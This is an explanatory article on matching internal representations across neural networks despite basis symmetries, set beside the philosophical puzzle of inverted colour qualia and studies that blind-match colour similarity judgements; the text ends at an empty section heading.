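# Can the concepts inside two different models be matched up when their internal coordinates are arbitrary?

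## What does it mean that a model's internal basis is arbitrary?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in steps, and each step passes on numbers that carry the information about the input that later steps use. Two networks trained separately on the same task can give nearly the same outputs even though these intermediate numbers look nothing alike. The question for machine learning is how far the concepts inside one network can still be matched with those inside the other. A related, older puzzle in philosophy is whether two people's colour experiences could differ without anyone noticing.

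The question matters in practice because an interpretation, probe or safety monitor made for one model may not carry over to another. If it doesn't, researchers have to start again with every new model.

### Layers, activations and concepts

Each step in the chain is a layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix (a table of numbers that training sets), usually applies a simple function to each result, and passes on a new list. A layer's output for one input is its *activation*, and each position in that list is a neuron. An activation is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The set of axes is the *basis*. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines language models in which this space has between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions.

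A *concept* is a property of inputs that a model represents and that a researcher can read off its activations, such as that a photograph shows a dog or that a request is harmful. Researchers usually do this with a *linear probe*. They run a few hundred labelled inputs through the model, record one layer's activation for each, and fit one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Because there is one weight per neuron, the weights are also an arrow in the activation space, and the probe's score depends only on how far the activation extends along that arrow. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that concepts are directions of this kind. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) takes this hypothesis literally and compares probe weights to study how concepts relate.

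A *feature* is a single neuron or direction that some method identifies as possibly representing one concept. It may represent that concept poorly. Tsatsos trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sounded harmful as harmful, so the direction had partly captured whether a prompt sounded harmful.

### One computation in two sets of coordinates

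Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first rises with the amount of fur in a picture, and the second with the amount of whiskers. For one photograph, the activation is (3, 1). The next layer computes a "cat score" with the readout weights (1, 2), which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

Turning the whole plane by 90 degrees sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The activation becomes (−1, 3) and the readout becomes (−2, 1). The score is (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 3, which is still 5. The score for every other photograph also stays the same, because it depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, which don't change when both arrows turn together. But the first neuron now holds the whisker value with its sign reversed, and the second holds the fur value. After a turn of 45 degrees, each neuron would hold a mixture of the two. Someone who had learned from the original network that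 "neuron 1 is fur" would be wrong about the turned one, and couldn't discover the mistake from its outputs.

A model's internal basis is arbitrary because the same network could be written in other axes, with the neighbouring weights adjusted to compensate, and still compute exactly what it did before. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the adjustment for a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. If a rotation Q turns the activation h into hQ, then each matrix W that takes h as its input must become QᵀW. The product hQQᵀW equals hW, since Q and its transpose Qᵀ cancel. In a numerical check, the cancellation held to within about 10⁻¹⁴, and a rotation without the compensating change altered the function.

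### Four kinds of symmetry

A *symmetry* is a transformation that does not change what we are comparing, which in the cat example is the output. Four kinds matter for networks. The table applies each to the same activation and readout, and the score is 5 in every row.

| Symmetry | (3, 1) becomes | (1, 2) becomes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | Each neuron's meaning, at a new position; all distances and angles between activations |
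| Rescaling neurons (the first one doubled) | (6, 1) | (½, 2) | Each neuron's meaning, in new units |
| Rotating the space (by 90 degrees) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | All distances and angles, but not what a neuron stands for |
| Any invertible linear map (the second neuron added to the first) | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | Whatever a linear probe can read, but in general neither distances nor angles |

A linear map multiplies the activation by a matrix, and it is invertible if another matrix can undo it. An affine map also adds a constant vector. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes how these kinds of map are related. Reordering is a special case of rotation if "rotation" includes mirror reflections, as it usually does in this literature (the technical term is orthogonal map). Rotations and rescalings are both invertible linear maps. The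 list therefore runs only roughly from specific to general, since doubling one neuron's activation is not a rotation and most rotations are not rescalings.

Training does not favor any one of the equivalent versions of a network. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that the usual methods for choosing random starting weights treat all neurons in a layer alike, and that with gradient-based training, reordering the starting weights reorders the trained weights in the same way. The role each neuron ends up with therefore depends on the random starting weights.

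### Which layers have a privileged basis

Which changes of basis leave a network's output the same depends on what lies between its weight matrices. If nothing lies between two matrices, any invertible map can be applied after the first and undone before the second. Transformers have such pairs of matrices in their attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that the two matrices that together set how much one word draws on another can absorb any invertible map and its inverse.

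Most networks also contain elementwise nonlinearities, functions that act on each neuron separately. The most common textbook example, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the activation (3, 1) unchanged, so the score is still 5. If the rotation comes first, ReLU turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and the rotated readout gives 3. No other readout can give the correct scores for both (3, 1) and (3, 7), which should score 17, because rotation followed by ReLU sends both activations to (0, 3).

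Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps pass through various nonlinearities. For ReLU, these are reorderings and positive rescalings. For sigmoid, they are only reorderings. Tanh also allows sign flips, as Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*.

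Such a layer has a *privileged basis*. The network treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron stands for, and only the neurons' order and scale are arbitrary. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the rest. The network recovered far better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. In a larger network, ResNet-50, they counted how many single directions matched a visual concept that people can name. The count fell as they rotated away from the neuron axes, but not in a version without ReLU at that point. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions built so that their preferred directions seldom coincide with the neuron axes, and found that the functions directly cause activations to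 line up with those directions.

A privileged basis does not guarantee one concept per neuron. When single neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers look for features along other directions. They often use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

The main pathway of a transformer is the *residual stream*, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its result through another, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream has no privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) likewise treats word embeddings and the residual stream as having no privileged basis, but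 treats the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers as having one.

The one complication is normalization, which brings the activation to a standard size before each layer. The common variant RMSNorm divides by the activation's overall length, which a rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) adds that the same rotation must be applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix, because they share one stream. Normalization steps usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these gains among the things that single out axes. However, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to fold the gains into the neighbouring matrices, after which rotation is an exact symmetry again.

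Trained transformers nevertheless show traces of a preferred basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over many coordinates. Yet applying a random rotation to every matrix in a variant of the model barely changed its error, and models with random rotations built in from the start of training learned equally well, so the computation did not depend on the axes. The researchers suspected that the preferred basis came from Adam, a training algorithm that sets its step size separately for each weight and therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

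Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for values that follow a bell curve and grows when a few coordinates dominate. It passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with plain gradient descent. The model was tiny and trained on children's stories, but only the optimizer differed between the two runs, and the result fits the findings from the larger model. The residual stream has at most a weak privileged basis, which comes from the training algorithm rather than the architecture.

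### What the evidence can fix

An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 0, 120 or 240 degrees and after a flip across any of its three lines of symmetry. Any two of these six moves done in a row have the same effect as one of the six, each move can be undone by one of the six, and the 0-degree turn changes nothing. A set of transformations with these properties is a *group*. The reorderings of ten neurons form a group with 3,628,800 members, and the rotations of a plane about a fixed point form a group with infinitely many.

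An *automorphism* is a relabelling of the items in a structure that keeps every relation between them the same. If Anna knows Ben, Ben knows Carl, and Anna and Carl are strangers, then swapping the names Anna and Carl leaves the pattern of acquaintance unchanged. Ben's name has to stay where it is because only he has two acquaintances, but Anna and Carl can't be distinguished by the pattern alone. Neuron reorderings also fit this definition, and *GradMetaNet* (2025) cites work that treats them as automorphisms of a network's computation graph.

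Something is *identifiable up to a symmetry* when the evidence determines it except for a stated kind of transformation. For example, a table of distances between towns determines their map, but not which way is north or whether the map is mirrored. Shahverdi and colleagues call a network's weights identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by a symmetry at each hidden layer, which the next layer undoes. Mathematicians have proved this for tanh and sigmoid networks, apart from degenerate cases such as duplicate neurons. Shahverdi and colleagues list the question as still open for ReLU networks. These results cover only networks that share an architecture and compute exactly the same function. Other theorems show that, under suitable conditions, models that behave identically have representations that differ only by a linear transformation.

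Real data can make a model's basis ambiguous in ways that its architecture does not. Bürgin and colleagues studied layers with deliberately uneven wiring, in which some neurons receive no signal from certain pixels. Such a neuron can often recover the missing value from correlated neighbouring pixels, so the neurons remain interchangeable on the images the network receives.

### Paired matching, tests by function and blind matching

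In *paired matching*, a researcher runs the same inputs through both models, so that each activation in one has a known counterpart in the other, and then fits a map between them. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, did this for 21 image classifiers and allowed only rotations. On 5,000 images not used in the fitting, the nearest point in another model belonged to the same image at least 64% of the time for every classifier, compared with a chance rate of one in 5,000. The choice of permitted maps determines in advance what counts as the same, and allowing only rotations is strict because a rotation cannot stretch one model's distances to fit the other's.

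Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the looser affine maps on three language models from different families. The models' spaces differ in dimension and basis, so a direction from one cannot be used directly in another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, and the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Models with a common ancestor may not need a map. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to models made by training those base models further. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' score on the main test set changed by less than 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

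A *test by function* uses part of one model inside another. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another through a connecting layer, a technique called stitching. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy dropped by less than about 10% at most of the layers. An unrestricted linear connection gave higher accuracy, so the neurons of separately trained networks are not simply the same neurons in a different order.

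*Blind matching* pairs items across two systems using only the relations inside each system, without knowing in advance which items correspond. Suppose we have two copies of a triangle with unlabeled corners. If the sides measure 3, 4 and 5, the lengths alone determine which corners correspond. If the triangle is isosceles, two matchings are equally good, and if it is equilateral, six are. There is one matching for each automorphism of the triangle, and measuring the sides more precisely will not reduce the number.

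## Could two people's colour experiences be swapped without anyone noticing?

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined two people who see the colours of flowers differently. A violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to the other, and vice versa. Both learned the same language, so they both call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they sort the flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body" to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Locke appears to have been the first to describe such a case explicitly.

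*Qualia* are the properties of experiences that make up what it is like to have them. The experiences of seeing a tomato and a fire engine share a quale that the experience of seeing grass lacks. The hypothesis of *inverted qualia* is that one person's experiences are systematically swapped relative to another's. By convention, Nonvert has ordinary colour vision, and Invert has had swapped experiences from birth. Tomatoes themselves are still red, and Invert calls them red.

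This is a case of blind matching. Nobody can compare Invert's experiences with Nonvert's directly, but both people can report which colours look alike, which of two is lighter and which seem to be mixtures. If the pattern of those relations is symmetrical, it allows several matchings between the two people's experiences, and Locke could be right that a swap would go unnoticed. Otherwise it allows only one.

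### Turning the hue circle

Hue is what distinguishes red from green or blue. Hues form a circle in which neighbours look alike. The Natural Color System, a standard scheme for ordering colours, places yellow, red, blue and green at the quarter points of this circle. These four are called *unique hues* because each has a shade with no trace of any other hue, such as a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. All other hues are *binary*, meaning every shade of them looks like a mixture of two unique hues. Every purple, for example, is both bluish and reddish. Red is opposite green and blue is opposite yellow, and nobody sees a reddish green or a bluish yellow.

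The usual way to fill in Locke's story is to turn this circle by 180 degrees. Reds change places with greens, blues with yellows, and bluish greens with yellowish reds. When Invert looks at a bowl of bananas and strawberries, she has the experience Nonvert would have when looking at blue bananas and green strawberries.

A 45-degree turn of the hue circle would be noticed. It takes red to orange, so Invert would say that a ripe tomato looks like a mixture of two colours, and Nonvert would disagree. Only eight moves take unique hues to unique hues. They are the symmetries of a square with the four unique hues at its corners: turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four reflections. The turn of 0 degrees changes nothing, so if colours differed only in hue, and this circle described them completely, seven swaps would go undetected.

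Philosophers often call such cases "spectrum inversion", but that phrase suggests reversing a rainbow from end to end, which is a different change. Reversing a rainbow would leave green where it is and exchange red, a unique hue, with violet, a binary one. It also wouldn't determine what happens to the many purples that no rainbow contains.

### Yellow is light, and dark yellow is brown

Colours also differ in saturation and lightness. Saturation is how vivid a colour is. Pastels have little of it, and black, white and grey have none. Lightness runs from black to white. Adding these two dimensions turns the hue circle into a solid, with lightness as the height, saturation as the distance from the central axis, and hue as the angle around it. The solid's real shape is uneven, so the half-turn no longer maps it onto itself, as it would if the solid were a perfect ball.

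Yellow is most saturated at a higher lightness than red or blue, so the most vivid yellow looks lighter to Nonvert than the most vivid blue. After a half-turn, the most vivid things Invert calls "yellow" give her the experience of vivid blue, so she will judge them darker than the most vivid things she calls "blue". Asking her to compare a lemon with a cornflower would expose the swap.

People can also distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. The Natural Color System doesn't show this difference because it spaces hues by how much of each unique hue they seem to contain. The older Munsell system has five evenly spaced main hues, with purple between blue and red, so blue and red are two places apart while yellow and green are next to each other. A half-turn has to fit the larger range of hues into the smaller one. Some bluish reds that Nonvert can tell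 apart would then give Invert the same experience of yellowish green, so she would fail a test that asked her to distinguish them.

Darkening colours reveals another asymmetry. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark yellow looks brown, which seems to be a different colour. After a half-turn, chocolate would look dark blue to Invert and a lemon would look a lighter blue, so she would naturally call them two shades of one colour. Navy cloth would look brown to her, and she would wonder why other people group it with the sky.

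### Palmer's three remaining swaps

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer pointed out in 1999 that three other swaps at least avoid the problem with yellow. To see why, we can give each colour three coordinates: r for how red it is (negative for green), y for how yellow it is (negative for blue), and l for how much lighter it is than middle grey (negative for darker). In a simplified version, vivid red is (1, 0, 0), vivid green is (−1, 0, 0), vivid yellow is (0, 1, ½) and vivid blue is (0, −1, −½).

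The half-turn reverses the signs of r and y. It maps yellow to (0, −1, ½), a vivid blue as light as yellow, but humans experience no such colour. Each of Palmer's three swaps rearranges the four vivid colours among themselves.

| Swap | (r, y, l) becomes | What it exchanges | What still tells against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | (−r, y, l) | Red with green; yellow, blue, black and white stay | Pale red is pink and seems a colour of its own, while pale green is still green |
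| Blue-yellow and black-white | (r, −y, −l) | Blue with yellow, black with white; red and green stay | Dark yellow looks brown, but its partner, light blue, looks blue |
| All three | (−r, −y, −l) | Every colour with its opposite | Dark yellow again, and pale bluish red looks pink while its partner still looks yellowish green |

These three swaps form a group together with the move that changes nothing. Doing any swap twice undoes it, and doing two different swaps in a row gives the third.

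The spacing between hues counts against all three swaps. On the Munsell circle, the stretch from blue to red is twice as long as the stretch from blue to green, from yellow to red, or from yellow to green. The red-green swap maps the long stretch onto the one from blue to green, the second swap maps it onto the one from yellow to red, and the third maps it onto the one from yellow to green. The only reflection of the circle that keeps the long stretch in place exchanges red with blue and yellow with green, and it fails because vivid yellow is lighter than vivid green.

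This evidence is stronger than that from brown and pink, because an experimenter can count the steps by asking people whether two patches look the same, without using any colour words. It is easier to dispute whether brown and pink are separate colours or only have separate names, and whether Palmer's candidates succeed depends partly on whether such categories count. The difference between warm and cool colours is open to a similar doubt. Red seems warm and blue seems cool, but people may have learned this from fire and water. If so, Invert would have learned to call the same objects warm. However, the philosopher C. L. Hardin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, suggests that the association may not be learned.

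### The argument from symmetry

The case against Locke can be set out in two premises and a conclusion.

1. A swap that leaves all behaviour unchanged must be an automorphism of colour experience: it must preserve every relation between colours that people can report or act on.
2. Human colour space has no automorphism apart from the one that leaves every colour where it is, or it has very few.
3. Therefore all swaps, or nearly all of them, would show up in what people say and do.

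The first premise holds because a swap that changes a relation, such as which of two colours is lighter, will lead Invert and Nonvert to answer at least one question differently. This assumes that Invert judges her experiences in the normal way. Someone could keep the swap undetectable by supposing that Invert also calls the darker of two experiences "lighter" whenever the swap would otherwise be noticed. But Invert would then differ from other people in her judgement as well as her experiences, and Locke's story was about someone whose experiences alone are different.

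A difference in colour experience may go unnoticed for a lifetime even if a test could detect it. In 1968 Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which wavelength of light looked purely green to them. The answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light only 15 nanometres away from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. People with normal colour vision differ in this way partly because their eyes have different lenses and light-sensitive pigments. One person may therefore experience a colour patch the way another person experiences a patch of a slightly different wavelength. This is a small shift rather than an inversion, and people have little reason to notice it until someone tests them.

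This description of the result assumes that two people's experiences can be meaningfully compared. On the Frege-Schlick view, experiences can be meaningfully compared only within one person's life, so Locke's hypothesis is neither true nor false. The logical positivists, who held that a claim is meaningless if no observation could bear on it, sometimes used the inverted spectrum as an example. The asymmetries weaken that example, because they give most versions of the hypothesis observable consequences.

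### Swapping what people do with colours

People also change colours in their imagination, such as when they picture a room in a different paint. Suppose that Invert is Nonvert's exact physical twin, except that her experiences of red and blue are swapped. For simplicity, we can describe each experience by its amounts of red, green and blue, like a colour on a computer screen. When Nonvert experiences the orange (9, 5, 1), Invert experiences (1, 5, 9). We call this swap of the first and last numbers s.

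Now both twins change a colour in imagination. If f is the change, Nonvert goes from x to f(x). Invert started from s(x), and to remain Nonvert's swapped twin she must arrive at s(f(x)). If the same change f takes place in her, she arrives at f(s(x)) instead. The twins therefore stay in step only if

f(s(x)) = s(f(x)) for every colour x.

In other words, the change must *commute* with the swap, meaning that their order makes no difference. Mathematicians call such a change *equivariant* under the swap. Dimming a colour is equivariant, because halving its three numbers and then exchanging two of them gives the same result as exchanging the two first and then halving all three.

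A rotation that moves the amount of red to green, green to blue and blue to red does not commute with the red-blue swap. It turns Nonvert's orange, (9, 5, 1), into (1, 9, 5), so Invert should get the swapped version, (5, 9, 1). But the same rotation turns Invert's orange, (1, 5, 9), into (9, 1, 5). Of the six ways to rearrange the three amounts, only the swap itself and leaving everything in place commute with the swap.

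Invert learned the word "red" from blood, which gives her what Nonvert would call a blue experience. When someone asks her in English to turn red into green, green into blue and blue into red, she does the opposite rotation in Nonvert's terms, moving blue to green, green to red and red to blue. This takes (1, 5, 9) to (5, 9, 1), which is the result she needs. Both twins report that they have followed the instruction, and neither notices anything odd in the other's report.

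Invert and her twin cannot both perform the same rotation and continue to match. This rules out a swap that exchanges red and blue experiences but leaves every mental operation on them unchanged. A defender of inverted qualia can still accept a swap that also changes the operations, but this requires a larger hypothesis, since Invert now differs from her twin in what she does when she imagines colours as well as in how they look to her. In the terms of the first premise, the rotation is another relation in the structure, and the red-blue swap is no longer an automorphism once we include it.

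### Perceivers with a symmetrical colour space

The second premise concerns human beings, and several philosophers have replied by imagining a different kind of perceiver. Sydney Shoemaker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, considered someone who sees only in black, white and shades of grey, roughly as in old films and photographs. These shades form a line from black to white, which can be reversed by swapping black with white and dark grey with light grey, while middle grey stays the same. Shoemaker thought it was enough that colour experience could have been like this, whatever it is actually like.

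The reversal is an automorphism only if the two halves of the line match in every respect. For example, there must be as many distinguishable greys below the middle as above it, and black must differ from white only in being at the other end. Shoemaker's example makes a symmetrical space easy to picture, but it doesn't show that the greys people actually see are symmetrical.

Ned Block considered hypothetical perceivers. People readily name light red ("pink") but not light green, and Block suggested that the human genome might explain this. There could then be people with nearly the same visual experience who found it equally natural to name both, and genetic engineering might even produce them. Removing each asymmetry in this way would lead to creatures whose colour space has a true symmetry. Hardin doubts this strategy. It rests on the questionable assumption that the experiences would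 stay nearly the same while the asymmetries disappeared. If these creatures no longer see brown as a separate colour, dark yellow may not look to them as it does to us.

David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reject both replies. They hold that every possible quality space (an arrangement of experiences by their similarities and differences) is asymmetrical. If they are right, the second premise holds for all perceivers, not just humans, and the first premise then implies that every swap is detectable.

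This is a very strong claim. Mathematics alone cannot support it, because symmetrical arrangements of points, such as an equilateral triangle, are easy to construct. The reason would have to lie in the nature of experience. One possibility is that a colour is the colour it is because of its relations to the others. Two colours that a symmetry exchanges have exactly the same relations, so on this view nothing would make them two different colours. Anyone who thinks that an experience has a character of its own, apart from its relations, will reject this view, and Locke's defenders and their critics disagree on exactly this point.

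### Why the asymmetries may not save functionalism

Much of the modern interest in Invert comes from a dispute about *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. If functionalism is true, two creatures with the same functional organization must have the same experiences. Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that inverted qualia threaten this view, because functionalism is false if Invert and Nonvert could be functionally alike and still experience a tomato differently.

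The asymmetries appear to offer functionalists a defence. A swap in a human would change which colours look lighter, which can be told apart and which seem to belong together, and these are all functional differences. Block replies that the asymmetries are contingent, so other creatures might lack them. Functionalism is a claim about every possible mind, so a functionalist can hardly say that human experiences are functional states but those creatures' experiences are not.

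Block is right that facts about human eyes and brains cannot establish a claim about every possible mind. But he still has to show that two creatures with the same functional organization could actually differ by a colour swap. A symmetrical colour space means only that the swap would preserve all the relations between colours, and the functionalist can say that such creatures have the same experiences. Two creatures that behaved alike but had different experiences would refute only behaviourism, the view that a mind is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. A functionalist could still point to a difference in their internal organization.

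Block and Fodor relied on the fact that a functionally undetectable inversion can be conceived without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that conceivable things can be impossible. For example, nobody could know without investigation that gold has atomic number 79, yet most philosophers accept that gold could not have had a different one.

Shoemaker tried to reach the inversion in smaller steps, starting from a case Ludwig Wittgenstein had described. A man wakes up and says that everything red now looks blue, everything blue looks red, and glowing coal looks cold. Most people would accept that his experiences had changed. Next, he gets used to the change and applies colour words as everyone else does, but still remembers how things used to look. Then he forgets, and behaves as he would if he had lost those memories without any swap. If all this is possible, it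 seems that somebody could have been in his final state from birth.

The asymmetries rule out the step at which he forgets, because he would still judge lightness and hue differently from other people. Daniel Dennett has separately suggested that once the man uses colour words without effort and notices nothing wrong, his experiences may have changed back, or he may be misremembering the old ones.

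Block's Inverted Earth story is designed to avoid the problem of memory. Travellers put on lenses that invert colours and fly to a planet where everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The two inversions cancel, and the travellers notice no change. The inhabitants call their yellow sky "blue", so the travellers can also talk with them normally. After fifty years there, Block argues, the travellers' word "red" means green, as it does for the inhabitants, and their thoughts about colour have changed in the same way. Yet their experiences have stayed the same. Red things now cause the experience that green things used to cause, and that experience guides the travellers' thoughts and actions about red things. If the causal role of an experience includes objects outside the body, then the role of each colour experience has changed while the experience itself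 has not.

The asymmetries are a problem here too, because real lenses could not swap yellow and blue without disturbing lightness and the number of distinguishable hues. A traveller's functional organization would therefore change on arrival. Block again replies that there could be a species for which the swap works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees a drawback in this reply, because anyone who may appeal to such remote possibilities could also appeal to a *zombie*, a functional duplicate of a person with no experiences at all. The argument against functionalism would then need no inversion. Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks that inversions are coherent and zombies are not. For those who don't share his view, inverted colours add little to the case against functionalism.

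### New colours in place of swapped ones

A swap rearranges a single set of colour experiences. Someone might instead have an entirely different set, with qualities no one else has ever experienced, but related to one another in all the same ways. Asymmetry in those relations doesn't rule this out, just as two lopsided triangles can have the same side lengths although one is made of steel and the other of wood.

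Two structures are *isomorphic* if we can pair their items so that every relation in one holds between the corresponding items in the other. Palmer's *isomorphism constraint* is the principle that behaviour can show how a person's colour experiences are related but not which experiences stand in those relations. By this principle, a behavioural test could detect the half-turn of the hue circle, but not a complete set of unfamiliar colours in the familiar pattern. Palmer saw more promise in biological interventions on a single person, because that person can compare experiences before and after. He thought objective knowledge of another person's experience was probably out of reach.

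Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, disputes the assumption behind Palmer's constraint that two sets of experiences could differ in quality while having all the same relations. He argues that nobody can coherently specify such a case, so it isn't even logically possible. He is therefore more hopeful than Palmer about what behavioural and biological science can discover.

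*Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) offers functionalists an easier way to accept the constraint, which poses no difficulty for them because they already argue for the same limits on what outside evidence can explain. The commentary adds that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations between colours and things outside colour space. If so, a map of which colours look alike captures only part of the structure that a swap would have to preserve. A swap that fits the map perfectly could still fail to preserve other relations, such as the links between colours and feelings of warmth.

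## Can colours be matched from similarity judgements alone?

Palmer's asymmetries suggest that most colour swaps would show up in behaviour, but real judgements may be too noisy to recover the right correspondence. Researchers have tested this with blind matching, in which people rate the similarity of pairs of colours and a computer uses only those ratings, without the colour names, to match one group's colours to another's. The same method works on neural networks, because rotating a network's basis does not change the distances between its activations.

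### A search over relabellings

Blind matching starts from two tables of distances, A and B, one for each system. A distance table is a similarity matrix in reverse, since larger numbers mean that two colours look less alike. A(i, j) is the distance between colours i and j in the first table. A relabelling π pairs each colour i in the first table with a colour π(i) in the second, and its cost is

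L(π) = Σ [A(i, j) − B(π(i), π(j))]²

To score a relabelling, we take the distance between two colours in the first table, subtract the distance between their partners in the second, square the result, and add up these squares for all pairs. The best relabelling has the smallest total. We never compare a colour in one table directly with a colour in the other.

Suppose two people judge how similar four colours are to one another and produce identical tables. Those judgements could place the colours at the corners of a square or of an uneven quadrilateral.

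| Pair | Distance on the square | Distance on the uneven quadrilateral |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 10 | 25 |
| Yellow and green | 10 | 52 |
| Green and blue | 10 | 60 |
| Blue and red | 10 | 39 |
| Red and green | 14 | 63 |
| Yellow and blue | 14 | 56 |

Four colours can be relabelled in 24 ways. On the square, the eight rotations and reflections all give zero error, so minimising the error can't identify the right one. Each of the other 16 relabellings puts opposite colours next to each other. This makes four distances wrong by 4 each, for a total squared error of 64 if we count each pair once.

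On the uneven quadrilateral, only the correct relabelling has zero mismatch, because all six distances differ and any other relabelling moves at least one pair of colours onto a pair with a different distance. The second-best relabelling gets all four colours wrong, swapping red with yellow and green with blue, and has a mismatch of 436. Swapping only yellow and blue gives a larger mismatch of 520.

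Real tables never agree perfectly, and the search has to settle for the lowest cost it can find. It also can't try every possibility, because the number of ways to relabel 93 colours has 145 digits. A method called *Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport* makes the search manageable by replacing the strict pairing with a table of weights, Γ. The weight Γ(i, k) expresses how probable it is that colour i corresponds to colour k. The method looks for the weights that minimize

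Σ [A(i, j) − B(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

Each of the n colours has a total weight of 1/n, which can be split among partners. If all of each colour's weight goes to a single partner, this formula equals L(π) divided by n². Because the weights can change gradually, a computer can start from random ones and improve them step by step. It may get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Researchers therefore repeat the search from many random starts and keep the result that gives the formula its lowest value. They use the colour names only at the end, to count how many colours the search matched correctly.

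### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied this method to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. The colour-blind participants said they were colour-blind, and an online test with numbers hidden in coloured dots supported their reports. Most of them probably had some form of red-green deficiency. In each trial, participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and used an eight-point scale to rate how different they looked.

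The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers had to pool ratings across participants. They drew 128 participants at random, took 75 ratings from each, and gave every colour a position in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances between positions fitted the ratings. They produced the second table in the same way from 128 other participants. They then ran the search from 200 random starts, and repeated the procedure for 20 random pairs of groups.

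The table below gives the average results. A colour counts as a first choice if its largest weight goes to the same colour in the other group.

| Groups compared | Right colour is first choice | Among top three | Among top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with typical colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

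Within each kind of group, the search matched about half the colours correctly, and it seems to have matched most of the others to similar colours. If a half-turn of the hue circle had fitted the two tables better than the true matching, the right colour would seldom have been among the top five.

The search failed to match colours between typical and colour-blind groups, even though their tables looked similar. In one example, the distances in the two tables had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 for two groups with typical vision. The search probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space, which changes the local arrangement but keeps much of the overall shape. Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of tables that all had correlations of about 0.7. Blind matching accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to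 no better than chance, so we can't tell from a correlation computed with the colour names attached whether the names could have been recovered.

These results are for groups, and pooling people's judgements can hide differences between individuals. If one person in ten had an unusual colour space, two random groups of 128 would contain about the same share of such people, and their averages could still match. The researchers also tried groups of 16, 32 and 64 people, but only groups of 128 matched clearly better than chance in every sample. They estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. In a University of Tokyo press release, the team said it plans to study individuals next.

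### Language models and vision models

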